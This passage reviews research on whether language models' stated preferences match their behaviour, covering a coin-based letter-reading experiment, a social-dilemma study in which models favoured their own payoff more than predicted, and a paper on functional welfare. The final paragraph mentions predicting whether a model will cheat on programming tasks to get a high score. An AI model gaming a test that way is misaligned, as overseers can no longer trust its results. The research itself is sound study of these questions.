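If a preference motivates a model, the model should be willing to give something up to satisfy it. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) tested this in a virtual environment where models could read letters on different subjects and their choices could earn or cost coins. The models' stated preferences correlated with their behavior, though more clearly in some models than in others, and changes to the set-up altered the responses. In some cases a model passed up the option that would have made it more productive at reading letters.

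The researchers consider whether models were simply collecting coins without weighing them against the content of the letters. They reply that all models would then have behaved alike, but the models behaved differently. This is only partly convincing, since models may also differ in how well they understand the rules or plan ahead. A clearer test would raise the price of a preferred letter step by step and check whether the price at which a model gives it up matches the letter's fitted utility.

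*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' moves in three social dilemmas with preferences fitted to their answers to separate questions. In a social dilemma, each player gains by acting selfishly, but everyone does better if all cooperate. When the models had no assigned character, they favoured their own payoff more in the games, and showed less concern for other players and the environment, than the fitted preferences predicted.

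The mismatch doesn't by itself show that the models' real preferences are selfish. A game with payoffs suggests that a player should score points, just as a question about values suggests that the answer should be considerate. The researchers also allow for poor decision-making by estimating how reliably a model picks the option it prefers. When they used the preferences and reliability estimated from one game to predict choices in another, the predictions were generally at least as accurate as those that assumed the character in the prompt would play almost perfectly.

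*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) makes a related point about studies of AI wellbeing, arguing that knowing which conversations a model prefers or tends to end reveals little about how well it performs tasks or whether it will cheat to get a high score. The paper recommends measuring how well things are going for a model relative to the goals it is pursuing. For example, a researcher trying to predict whether a model will cheat on programming tasks would learn more from how it behaves when it is failing one than from whether it prefers writing poetry to doing paperwork.
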